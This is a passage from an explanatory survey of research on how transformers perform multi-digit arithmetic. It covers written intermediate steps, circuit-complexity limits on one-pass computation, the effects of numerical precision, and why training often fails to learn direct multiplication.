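Lee and colleagues also trained models on scratchpads with random digits and carries in the working but correct final answers. These models needed more examples than models trained on correct working, but they also reached full accuracy, so they must have learned to find the answer without relying on the working. Models trained on plain answers had stalled at about 85%. The meaningless extra tokens may therefore have helped, as filler can, though the experiment wasn't designed to show this.

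### Putting the procedure in the prompt

A model can also pick up a procedure from its prompt, without any training. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, three addition problems worked out in great detail, with answers of at most five digits. On new sums with 19-digit answers, Codex got 90.5% right, compared with 9.5% when the prompt contained only questions and answers. They call this method *algorithmic prompting*.

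Zhou and colleagues try to make every step in their prompt unambiguous. A worked example that shows only which columns carry fits many rules, including the rule that the second column always carries, so the prompt includes the calculation behind each carry. It also copies the remaining digits onto every line, as in the scratchpad for 487 + 356, so that Codex never has to find, say, the seventh digit from the right. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed either feature.

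Codex followed the procedure. Whenever its final answer was right, all its intermediate steps were right too. When Zhou and colleagues put a mistake into every step of the examples, accuracy dropped to almost zero, but mistakes in just a few steps lowered it only slightly.

Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers one digit at a time takes *n*² products, which would have made the text too long. Zhou and colleagues had Codex multiply one digit by up to three digits at a time, which was about as much as it could do reliably in one step. On problems with seven-digit answers, where one of the two numbers was always below 1,000, Codex got 79.7% right with this method, compared with 5.5% with an ordinary chain of thought. The best step size therefore depends on what the model can already do directly.

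### Reading the same number of symbols at every step

When there are many numbers to add, even a single column becomes a large step. The units digit of a sum of eleven numbers depends on eleven digits. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, avoided this by having the model keep a running total. For 57 + 48 + 96 it writes

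`057+048+096=000>750>501>102`

The digits of each number after the equals sign are written in reverse, so the totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201. Each new digit requires one digit of the previous total, one digit of the next number and the carry, however many numbers are being added. Cho and colleagues examined the attention heads of trained models. When there were eleven numbers, a head in a model without running totals spread its attention over eleven positions, while each head in a model with running totals concentrated on one or two.

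Their multiplication format has two stages. For 37 × 925, the model first writes the products of 37 with 5, 2 and 9. It then adds them up with a running total, shifting each product one place further left than the one before.

Small steps alone did not let these models handle longer problems. Cho and colleagues trained them on sums of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. Models that used the running total but standard methods of marking each token's position failed on sums of thirteen numbers with thirteen digits each.

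The models did far better when digits with the same place value shared a position label and a second label showed which numbers belonged together. With these labels, two-layer models adding thirty numbers of thirty digits each got at least 90% of the problems right in the median training run. Solving one such problem requires a model to write 1,023 correct tokens in a row. Multiplication was harder, but median accuracy was still at least 78% for numbers of up to 20 digits multiplied by numbers of up to 15.

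The labels mark which digits belong together, which the model would otherwise have to work out. But they have to be designed for a particular task, so the result does not carry over directly to a general language model.

### How a model uses what it has written

Nearly every row in the tables above begins with finding something earlier in the text. Attention heads do this. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, gives a simple example from a counting task, in which a head attends to "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5".

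Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *How to think step-by-step*, studied the heads of a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, as it wrote a chain of thought. The task was logic with made-up words, not arithmetic. In one problem, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model must work out whether Max is bright. To do this, it has to copy statements from the problem, choose which to use next, and draw conclusions such as "Max is a tumpus".

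For each step, Dutta and colleagues looked for the heads whose output indicated the correct next word, and traced where those heads got that word. These heads were all in the second half of the network. Heads in the first half mostly moved information between words that a statement connects, such as "lempus" and "tumpus".

Some heads took the word from what the model had just written, others from the question, and others from the worked examples in the prompt, where the same made-up word had a different role. The steps that drew a conclusion had heads that used the model's own text, while many of the copying steps relied on the question. So a model can sometimes bypass a result it has written and use another source.

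Zhu and colleagues tested whether it does so in arithmetic by changing written results, as Lanham and colleagues had done with word problems. They used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which they had trained on the multiplication format shown earlier and which was close to perfect with written steps. They changed one number in the model's working for a product of two four-digit numbers, deleted everything after that number and let the model continue. They counted the intervention as successful if the model ended up with exactly the answer that the changed number implied.

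In one case, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7 and had written a carry of 2 from 3 × 7 = 21. When Zhu and colleagues changed the carry to 4, the model used the 4 in the next column and got 59471 instead of the correct 59451. Overall, 7,383 of 9,999 interventions (74%) succeeded.

The failures fall into several groups:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model took a shortcut past the changed value | 1,291 |
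| It added the partial results incorrectly | 767 |
| Its partial result did not match the digits it had written | 496 |
| It copied a partial result incorrectly | 6 |
| Other | 56 |

The shortcuts usually occurred when one of the digits was 0 or 1. In one example, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was working out 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed as it should, but the model still gave the result as 7967000. It had apparently copied 7967 from the question instead of using the digits it had written in its working.

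The 767 errors in addition arose in the step that this format doesn't divide into columns, so they may have more to do with the size of that step than with whether the model uses its working. But the same model rarely made such errors when the numbers hadn't been altered. Perhaps the altered numbers conflicted with what the model could partly infer from the question. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

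Zhu and colleagues also tested how much the wording matters. Accuracy did not fall when they removed words such as "Calculate" and "carry" and left only the numbers and symbols, or when they replaced the digit and carry of each step with a single vector that the model passed on to itself. So the intermediate values were the useful part for this model. Zhou and colleagues had found that words helped Codex somewhat, but Codex had to learn the procedure from the prompt, whereas Zhu and colleagues' model had already learned it in training.

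The model could do only a limited amount of calculation between one stored value and the next. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a puzzle that asks for the path with the highest total through a grid of numbers. Normally the model stored one value for each square, computed with one comparison and one addition. When they merged neighbouring values so that the model had to do up to three such operations between stored values, accuracy stayed high for one- or two-digit values but dropped to nearly zero for larger ones.

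If a model calculates one step at a time, its internal state shouldn't contain the final answer until it has almost finished. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for the answer inside Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks, while the models wrote their chains of thought. In one task, the model counts how often a digit occurs in a sequence and says whether the count is even or odd. With three, two or one digits still to count, the probe gave the right answer a probability of about 0.5, the same as guessing. Once the smaller model had counted the last digit, the probability jumped to 0.97. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern.

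The probes could predict the next couple of tokens fairly well, but usually not much beyond that. They could predict further ahead in chains with a very regular format, where the next several tokens are easy to guess. On general-knowledge questions, the probes found hints of the answer near the start of the chain. These hints were less accurate than the model's answer when it had to respond directly, so Xu and colleagues regard them as a rough first impression rather than the result of a hidden plan.

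A probe can detect information only in certain forms, so a flat line at 0.5 doesn't prove that the model has no information about the answer. The tasks also didn't include column addition or long multiplication. Still, the results agree with those of the interventions. On problems that need many dependent steps, these models mostly seem to work from what they have just written.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

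A model that can do every step can still fail at the whole calculation, often because it loses its place. *Your Context Is Not an Array* (2024) attributes much of the trouble with longer sums to the difficulty of finding a digit by its position. Matching markers beside digits that belong together helped a model choose the right pair at each step. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports that similar markers allowed small models to add 50-digit numbers, which were longer than any they had trained on.

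Another remedy is to move the numbers instead of marking them. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) describes a scratchpad in which the model shifts both numbers by one digit after every column, so the next pair of digits is always in the same place. A scratchpad without such help may not be enough. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023), scratchpads helped models with longer problems only in addition, and even there the way the model represented positions mattered.

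Copying the remaining digits onto every line avoids the search, but it creates more opportunities for copying errors. Zhou and colleagues checked each kind of operation in Codex's additions:

| Operation | Correct, all questions | Correct, questions with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add two digits and the carry | 100% | 100% |
| Work out the new carry | 99.8% | 94.9% |
| Copy the answer so far | 99.1% | 78.2% |
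| Copy the remaining digits of the first number | 99.6% | 88.5% |
| Copy the remaining digits of the second number | 97.9% | 46.2% |

Codex never added a column incorrectly. In more than half of the questions it got wrong, it had miscopied the remaining digits of the second number. Most of the errors came early, when the lists were longest. Codex dates from 2022, and newer models may well copy more reliably.

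Models can also leave out steps or stop early. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on the separate operations in a multiplication: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, picking out a digit by its position, and attaching a digit to the front of a number. The model reached at least 99% accuracy on each. They then trained it on written solutions that combined these operations to multiply a four- to six-digit number by a single digit.

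Training on parts helped, but the model still solved only 42.1% of new problems of this kind, compared with 13.5% without that training. A solution contains dozens of operations, so even rare errors add up. The model also had trouble producing all the steps in one reply, so Ben Slama and Armetta had to ask it to continue, up to ten times per problem.

A more mundane problem may have been that the model practised finding digits from the wrong end. In the training example that Ben Slama and Armetta print for picking out a digit, the third digit of 393721 is 3, which is correct counting from the left. But their solutions count from the right, so digit 1 of 5847 is 7. This explanation assumes that the other training examples followed the same convention as the printed one.

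## Could one forward pass do the whole calculation in principle?

Qwen3-235B has 94 layers, so a single forward pass runs through 94 layers in sequence, however long the question is. Each written token adds another pass, so a chain of thought of 100 tokens gives the model up to 9,400 layers in sequence. If the number of dependent steps in a calculation has to grow with the length of the question, a model that answers directly must fail on long enough questions, however good its training.

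It is hard to know which calculations need that many steps in a row. People add one column at a time, but a faster method might handle all the columns at once. Theorists study such questions with circuits.

### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns some input bits into one output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which determines how long the calculation takes if the gates work in parallel.

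*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines the relevant classes of problems. In each class, the number of gates can grow only polynomially with the input length *n*, for example as *n*² or *n*³.

| Class | Gates | Depth | Example from arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | Fixed | Adding two integers |
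| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half their inputs are 1 | Fixed | Multiplying two integers |
| NC1 | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | Grows with log *n* | Evaluating a nested expression of small numbers |

Addition is in AC0 because a circuit can find all the carries at the same time. A column receives a carry if some column to its right sums to 10 or more and every column in between sums to at least 9. In 5678 + 4322, the units sum to 10 and the tens and hundreds each sum to 9, so the thousands receive a carry. A circuit can check this without first working out the carries into the tens and hundreds. Longer numbers need more gates, but the circuit's depth stays the same.

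Multiplication is harder because it involves counting. In 1011 × 1111 = 1123221, the middle digit of the answer is 3, which is the number of ones in 1011. A circuit that can multiply can therefore count ones, but mathematicians proved in the 1980s that no AC0 circuit can tell whether more than half of its input bits are 1. Majority gates perform this test directly, and with them a fixed depth is enough to multiply numbers of any length.

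In a balanced expression with 16 numbers, a circuit can do eight operations at once, then four, then two, then one. Doubling the length adds only one more round. Lopsided expressions need regrouping first, but the depth still grows only with log *n*. Every problem in AC0 is also in TC0, and every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. Most theorists believe some problems in NC1, including evaluating nested expressions, are not in TC0.

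A transformer's forward pass resembles a TC0 circuit because it has a fixed number of layers and an attention head can do a form of counting within one layer, by averaging over all earlier positions. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC0.

### Nested expressions and systems of equations

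Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied this to two tasks. One is evaluating an expression made of numbers, brackets and the four basic operations. The other is solving *m* linear equations in *m* variables that have a single solution. Both tasks use only remainders after division by a prime number *p*, so 3 + 5 = 1 if *p* is 7. Every number is an integer from 0 to *p* − 1 and is a single token.

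Their result for direct answers assumes that TC0 and NC1 are different classes and that the model has log precision, meaning that the number of bits in each number inside it grows only with log *n*. For any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on vector dimension as a function of *n*, there is some expression length *n* at which no transformer within those limits gets every expression right. The same is true of the equations once there are enough variables.

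A log-precision transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve only problems in TC0, and evaluating these expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC1. If such a transformer could evaluate them all, every problem in NC1 would be in TC0, contradicting the proof's assumption that some are not.

With written steps, a small transformer is enough. For expressions, the model does one operation at a time and copies everything else:

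`(3+5)×(6−2) = 1×(6−2) = 1×4 = 4`

Feng, Zhang and colleagues constructed a transformer with five layers and five attention heads per layer that can write such a solution for any expression of up to *n* tokens. The length of its vectors doesn't depend on *n*. For equations, four layers are enough, and each written step removes one variable from all the equations but one. The heads and MLP layers only have to copy stretches of text, count symbols and choose between cases. The model has to write far more than it would for a direct answer, but it can be much smaller because each token it writes adds to the depth of the whole calculation.

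These theorems use remainders, which limits what they can explain about ordinary arithmetic. The calculations involve no long numbers or carries, so all the difficulty comes from operations that depend on one another.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues also trained small transformers on these tasks, with a million examples for each level of difficulty. The expressions had four to six operations and the systems had three to five variables. They added two problems that have step-by-step solutions: finding the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, and finding the edits with the smallest total weight that turn one string into another. Three-layer models that wrote out their steps were almost perfect on all four tasks. Models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, even with five layers, although extra layers usually helped. A three-layer model trained on written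 solutions with up to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

These scores agree with the theorem but don't follow from it. The theorem guarantees failure only at some length, which could be far beyond six operations. A five-layer network may well be able to evaluate four operations in one pass, in which case the models failed to learn a solution that exists.

### How the benefit grows with the number of steps

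In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) asked how much a transformer gains if the number of tokens it may write before the answer grows with *n* at different rates. They assumed log precision, whereas Li and colleagues studied transformers with constant precision, where the numbers inside the model have the same number of bits however long the input is.

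| Tokens before the answer | Log precision (Merrill and Sabharwal) | Constant precision (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Only problems in AC0 |
| In proportion to log *n* | Only problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in AC0 |
| In proportion to *n* | Can imitate any finite-state machine | Can imitate any finite-state machine |
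| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Every problem that circuits of polynomial size can solve |

A finite-state machine reads one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. Column addition from the units upwards works this way, with one state for a carry and one for no carry. Addition has a parallel shortcut, but tracking five cards through a long series of shuffles probably doesn't, since theorists widely believe that this problem is outside TC0.

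In both papers, the transformer can compute more because it uses the text it writes as memory. Merrill and Sabharwal have it write one token for each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Li and colleagues showed that *T* written tokens are enough to reproduce a circuit with *T* gates. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions assume idealised attention and slightly altered normalisation, but their limits on what transformers can do hold without these assumptions.

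A few steps don't add much. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem that a number of steps proportional to log *n* would help solve. A scratchpad for column addition has a line for every column, so its length grows at least in proportion to the number of digits.

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers on four problems. One was adding numbers modulo a fixed number, which is in TC0, and a single layer was enough to tell whether a sum of bits was odd or even. The other three, which theorists believe are inherently sequential, were combining permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a circuit. Models that wrote out the steps needed only a few layers for these three, while models that answered directly needed many layers or failed.

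### Long multiplication and numerical precision

The depth argument doesn't explain why models get plain long multiplication wrong. Adding and multiplying two integers are both in TC0, so fixed depth is no obstacle to either, however long the numbers are.

In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that transformers can solve arithmetic problems by constructing ones that do. Membership in TC0 doesn't by itself prove that a transformer can solve a problem. Their models read numbers in tokens of a few digits, as real language models do, and write only the answer. The number of layers stays fixed as the numbers get longer, and the table gives the vector length needed.

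| Task | Constant precision | Log precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two *n*-digit numbers | *n*² is enough | A fixed length is enough |
| Adding many numbers | No polynomial is enough | A fixed length is enough |
| Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers | No polynomial is enough | *n*² is enough |

The count of *n*² entries omits a constant factor. For 20-digit numbers, *n*² is only 400, and the vectors in large models have thousands of entries, so the construction isn't obviously too large for a real model.

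Precision matters because column totals in long multiplication can be large, like the 350 in 9999 × 9999, while a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. A low-precision model has to spread such a total over many components of its vector, and the number of components it needs grows faster than any polynomial. The impossibility results in the table follow from the proof that AC0 circuits can't count, so they hold whether or not TC0 and NC1 are different.

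Feng, Yang and colleagues trained small models from scratch to compare 32-bit numbers with bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can't represent every whole number above 256 exactly. When adding two numbers of up to 32 digits, the models stayed above 94% accuracy in both formats. In multiplication, the bfloat16 models did markedly worse than the 32-bit ones, starting at three-digit numbers for models with three layers and four-digit numbers for models with five.

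They also tested Llama 3.1 8B in its usual 16-bit format and in a 4-bit version. The 4-bit version did worse on every task, and its accuracy was nearly 20% lower when adding three longer numbers. This is weaker support for the theorem, because the 4-bit method rounds the model's stored weights, while the theorem concerns the values the model computes as it runs. Rounding the weights could harm arithmetic in other ways.

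Which real formats count as log precision is also a matter of judgment, because every format has a fixed number of bits. Feng, Yang and colleagues count 32 bits as log precision because models read at most a few hundred thousand tokens, and the base-2 logarithm of 100,000 is about 17. By that reasoning, 16 bits nearly qualifies too, and Feng, Zhang and colleagues had already given both 16 and 32 bits as examples of realistic precision. The theory therefore gives clearer reason for concern about 4-bit numbers than about the difference between 16 and 32 bits.

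### Whether TC0 and NC1 are different

The proof that direct answers must fail on nested expressions depends on TC0 and NC1 being different classes. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) described their separation as widely believed but unproven, and as a fundamental open problem.

AI systems have since solved several famous problems in complexity theory, but apparently not this one. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that an OpenAI model had produced by 7 October. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. None of the headings mentions TC0 or NC1.

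In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof neither implies the corresponding separation for Boolean circuits nor provides a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. Whether TC0 equals NC1 therefore still seems to be open, and the lower bound for nested expressions remains conditional.

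### From long inputs to a finite model

Even if TC0 and NC1 are different, the theorem doesn't specify the length at which a particular model must fail, which could be ten operations or ten million. For numbers of limited length, a large enough network could in principle store every answer. A table of the products of two four-digit numbers would have 81 million entries, which is large but possible. For two twenty-digit numbers, the table would have about 8 × 10³⁹ entries.

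The theorem also rules out only perfect accuracy, so a model could fail on a few contrived expressions and still get nearly all ordinary ones right. The computer scientist Daniel Hsu pointed out to Quanta Magazine that a transformer might do well on special cases of a problem it can't solve in general.

*Ceiling of a Task* addresses this second gap with problems where direct answers must fail on typical inputs, again under an assumption about the limits of circuits. One problem is equivalent to tracking an icosahedron, a solid with 20 identical faces, through a series of rotations. The icosahedron has 60 possible orientations, so a random guess is right one time in 60. When the series is long enough, a model that answers directly can do no better than guessing.

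The same paper measured how many successive rotations small transformers could track in one pass, after training that gave them the correct orientation at every step. Models with two layers could track about 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. One pass can thus cover many more steps than the model has layers, presumably because the model combines neighbouring rotations in parallel. A language model with dozens of layers might have room for a fairly long calculation, so its failures on short ones need another explanation.

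One possible explanation is that a network can represent a solution without being able to learn it. Theorists can set a transformer's parameters by hand, but training has to find them through many small adjustments based on examples. A one-pass solution to long multiplication exists in theory, but training often fails to find it.

*Ceiling of a Task* contains a simpler example of this. When the task was to add 128 numbers modulo 60, the four-layer models learned to answer directly with full accuracy. Another task combined rotations of a tetrahedron with addition modulo 5, and also had 60 possible answers. A circuit of fixed depth can solve it, but the trained models got only a quarter of the answers right. They had learned the part of the calculation that doesn't depend on order, and guessed the rest.

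Training could fail in the same way when models wrote only some of their steps. On the icosahedron task, models that wrote the orientation after every rotation were always right, but models that wrote it only at regular intervals did no better than guessing. A lack of depth is unlikely to explain the failures at short intervals, since four layers were enough to follow about 30 rotations in a single pass.

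## Why do models fail to learn the one-pass solution?

A two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer can multiply two four-digit numbers without writing any intermediate results. Bai and colleagues trained two such models from scratch on the same 80,800 problems, with the digits of every number in reverse order. One learned from questions and answers alone and got less than 1% of new products right. The other also saw written steps early in its training, but by the end it answered directly and got 100% right. Both models have the same layers and heads, so a lack of depth can't explain the first model's failure.

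The failed model stopped improving after 13 epochs (passes through the training data) and was no better after 60. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but nearly every answer had at least one wrong digit. A model with 12 layers did equally badly.

### Taking the steps away gradually

The successful model learned by *implicit chain of thought*, a training method that starts with written steps and then removes them, so that the model has to do them internally. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea with a more complicated procedure. A "teacher" model learned to write out the steps, a second model learned to predict the teacher's internal activity from the question alone, and a third used those predictions to give the answer. With this method, the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium multiplied two five-digit numbers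 correctly 96% of the time, compared with 2% after ordinary training.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, used a schedule for deleting text instead. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. All the numbers are in reverse, and the steps disappear from the left:

```
Stage 0:  21 × 43 = 84+063 = 804
Stage 1:  21 × 43 =  4+063 = 804
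Stage 2:  21 × 43 =   +063 = 804
...
Stage 6:  21 × 43 =        = 804
```

Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per epoch, and training was unstable because each deletion suddenly made the task harder. To soften this, they removed extra tokens ahead of schedule about 2% of the time. They also reset the optimizer after each deletion, clearing the running estimates that determine how far each parameter moves. Without either measure, accuracy collapsed and didn't recover. Removing 16 tokens per epoch also failed.

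Deleting from the right worked much worse than deleting from the left. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones, leaving the model only a few positions in which to compute them internally. Success also depended on the random seed. Of two otherwise identical runs on nine-digit numbers, one succeeded and the other failed.

These are the results for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters:

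| Training | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 7 × 7 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Written steps, also used when answering | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Predicting a teacher's activity (2023) | 97% | 10% | not tested | not tested |
| Gradual removal of steps (2024) | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

In 2023, the 10% in the third row was a reason to think that 12 layers might be too few for five-digit numbers. The same model reached 95% with gradual removal, so the obstacle was the training method.

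A 12-layer model can learn to multiply two nine-digit numbers without any of the 246 tokens of written working. It still writes the 18 digits of the answer one at a time, lowest first, so it has 18 passes. But each pass has to produce a finished digit.

Some calculations don't fit in a single pass. On 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small couldn't drop all the written steps, but with some of them left it got over 70% right at four times the speed of full working. On the GSM8K word problems, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 38% after ordinary training, 51% after gradual removal and 68% with written steps. Solgi, Tian and Zhang (2026) note in *LoRi* that implicit methods still often do worse than written reasoning. A later method, *SIM-CoT* (2025), makes training more stable by giving the model feedback on each hidden step instead of only on the answer.

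### How the successful model finds its products

Bai and colleagues examined the internals of their two-layer model to see how it multiplies. For example, in 4321 × 8765 = 37,873,565, the third digit from the right is 5. Its column contains the products 3 × 5, 2 × 6 and 1 × 7, which sum to 34. The column to its right totals 16 and carries 1, which brings the total to 35. The model should write 5 and carry 3.

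In reversed addition, a model can work out the carry from the digit it has just written. Multiplication doesn't allow this, because a written 6 could come from a total of 6, 16 or 26. To find the carry, the model has to go back to the products that make up the total.

It does this in two stages. In the first layer, each head at a given position attends to just two digits, one from each number, and leaves information about that pair at the position. In the second layer, when the model is about to write a digit of the answer, other heads collect the pairs they need from those positions. For the third digit of the example, the pairs are:

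| Where the model stores the pair | Digits in the pair | Product | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the 5 of 8765 | 3 and 5 | 15 | This column |
| At the 7 of 8765 | 2 and 6 | 12 | This column |
| At the 7 of 8765 | 1 and 7 | 7 | This column |
| At the first digit of the answer | 2 and 5 | 10 | The carry |
| At the first digit of the answer | 1 and 6 | 6 | The carry |

The product of the two units digits, 1 × 5, has little effect on this column, and Bai and colleagues are less sure where the model gets that product. They found similar patterns for all eight digits of the answer.

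An attention head that divides its attention between two digits outputs αA + (1 − α)B, where A and B are vectors for the two digits and α is the share of attention on the first. This mixture identifies the pair but doesn't give their product, so another component, presumably an MLP layer, has to turn 3 and 5, for example, into 15.

Attention patterns show which positions a head attends to, but not whether the model uses the information there. So Bai and colleagues also changed individual digits of the question and measured how the model's scores for each answer digit changed. In the successful model, the scores for each answer digit responded to changes in the question digits it depends on. In the failed model, the scores for the middle answer digits did not respond to some of the question digits they depend on. Probes could also read the column total much more accurately from the successful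 model's internal activity than from the failed model's.

### Why ordinary training gets stuck

Each small adjustment in training should reduce the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts the right tokens. Bai and colleagues tracked the loss separately for each digit of the answer. The failed model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in the middle. By then all the remaining loss came from those four digits, so every adjustment was meant to improve them, yet their loss did not fall. They conclude that the model had reached a *local optimum*, where no small change helps even though a much better solution exists.

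A plausible reason is that a model gains little from computing only part of a column. If it finds 3 × 5 and 2 × 6 but misses 1 × 7, it gets 28 instead of 35 and writes 8 instead of 5. Its guess is hardly better than before it found the first two products, so training barely rewards progress until nearly all the links are in place.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found the same weakness in the middle when they trained a one-layer transformer to multiply two five-digit numbers. These are its accuracies for the digits of the ten-digit answer, with the highest digit on the left:

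| 1st | 2nd | 3rd to 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91.3% | 39.9% | Between 9.5% and 13.4% | 32.6% | 100% |

Guessing would give about 10%, so the model had learned almost nothing about the middle digits. None of its complete answers was right.

Multiplying by a single digit is easier, and Qiu and colleagues saw the model learn this task in stages. It first learned the columns that need only a product, then those that also receive a carry, and last those where a carry causes a further carry. When the number being multiplied had 40 or 50 digits, *Shattered Compositionality* found that models learned the answer's digits from both ends at once.

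If the missing links are the problem, a training signal that rewards the model for building them should solve it. Bai and colleagues added an *auxiliary loss*, a second quantity for training to reduce:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × error in the predicted column totals

Here λ sets how much the second part counts. At each digit of the answer, a simple linear readout from two second-layer heads had to predict the column total, such as the 35 in the example. With this addition, the two-layer model reached 99% without seeing a written solution. It learned the digits at the ends of the answer first and the middle digits last. It used a similar arrangement of stored pairs, but also had a head that attended to all the digits it needed at once.

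The auxiliary loss probably works because it rewards partial progress. An estimate of 28 is closer to 35 than 15 is, so each product the model finds reduces the error, even while the written digit is still wrong. But the remedy is specific to multiplication, and someone has to know the right intermediate quantity in advance.

### How general the failure is

Some models have learned to get most multi-digit products right without writing any steps. The University of Chicago therefore went too far when, in an article about this work, it described the failed model as trapped, however long it trains and however large it gets. In their 2023 work on implicit chain of thought, Deng and colleagues included ordinary training on ten times as many examples as Bai and colleagues used. GPT-2 Medium got 76% of products of two four-digit numbers right, although the larger GPT-2 Large got only 34%. Deng and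 colleagues also cite MathGLM, a model with 2 billion parameters that learned from 50 million examples of increasing difficulty and got 90% of five-digit products right without writing any steps.

Qiu and colleagues found that accuracy depends on both the model's depth and the order in which it writes the answer's digits. On products of two five-digit numbers, their one-layer model got nothing right in either order, while a deeper model got 79.1% right in the usual order and 99.9% with the digits reversed. Bai and colleagues' 12-layer model also used reversed digits but still failed. The two experiments differ in their data and other settings, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

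Small changes to the text can also help. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), putting a space between consecutive digits enabled a six-layer model with 4.8 million parameters to learn the carries in four-digit multiplication while answering directly, highest digit first. The model's million training examples also included more problems with many carries than random sampling would give. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) reports that models the size of GPT-2 Small learned arithmetic well after changes to the data format or to how they represent position. According to Deng and colleagues, one of these models learned products of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems.

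So ordinary training can find a direct solution, but it often needs help from the data, the format or the model's depth. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes that multiplication inherently requires long-range links. It arranges the products of binary digits in a grid and trains a network to update the grid by a local rule. The network applies this rule repeatedly until the grid stops changing. This method avoids long-range links by taking many small steps, as a written procedure does, so it doesn't make the one-pass solution any easier to learn.

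### Parity, the standard hard case

Theorists usually study this kind of failure with a simpler problem called *parity*. The learner sees strings of bits, each labelled by whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even. The hard part is finding those positions, which are not given. Once they are known, the calculation is easy enough for a single transformer layer.

Suppose 8 of 16 positions determine the answer. A learner that has found seven of them still does no better than guessing, because the eighth bit reverses the answer half the time. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight positions from 16, and every wrong choice predicts the answers equally badly, so the learner can't tell from the examples whether it is getting closer. This is a more extreme version of the problem with the middle digits of a product.

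Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that training on answers alone fails when the strings are long, unless the number of training steps grows faster than any polynomial in the string length. They then broke the problem into steps that each combine two values. Eight bits, for example, take seven calculations: four to find the parity of each pair of bits, two to combine those results in pairs, and one to get the final answer. When the training data included the correct result of each calculation, a simplified one-layer transformer learned the task in a single update. Each step depends on only two values, and there are only 120 ways to choose two positions from 16.

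The negative result assumes that the learner sees only an average over the examples, and that this average may contain small errors chosen to hinder learning as much as possible. Kim and Suzuki point out that a method that can compare examples directly solves parity easily, using the elimination method for systems of linear equations.

### The cost of the hardest step

Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, proved a more general result about learning from examples in a prompt. If the examples show every intermediate result, the model can learn all the steps from the same examples, so it needs only as many as the hardest step requires:

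examples needed for the whole task = the largest number needed for any one step

The model has to learn each step more accurately than the whole chain needs to be, because errors add up. Yang and colleagues warn that the result assumes a fixed number of steps, and that errors can grow exponentially as the chain gets longer.

They tested the idea on GPT-4o with sequences of additions, subtractions and multiplications on a pair of integers. The model saw ten examples and had to work out the hidden sequence and apply it to new numbers. It succeeded 97% of the time with one operation, and 35% with two operations and no intermediate result. With eight operations and every intermediate result shown, it succeeded 56% of the time. Eight one-operation steps were therefore easier than a single two-operation step, although the drop from 97% to 56% shows that adding steps also lowers accuracy.

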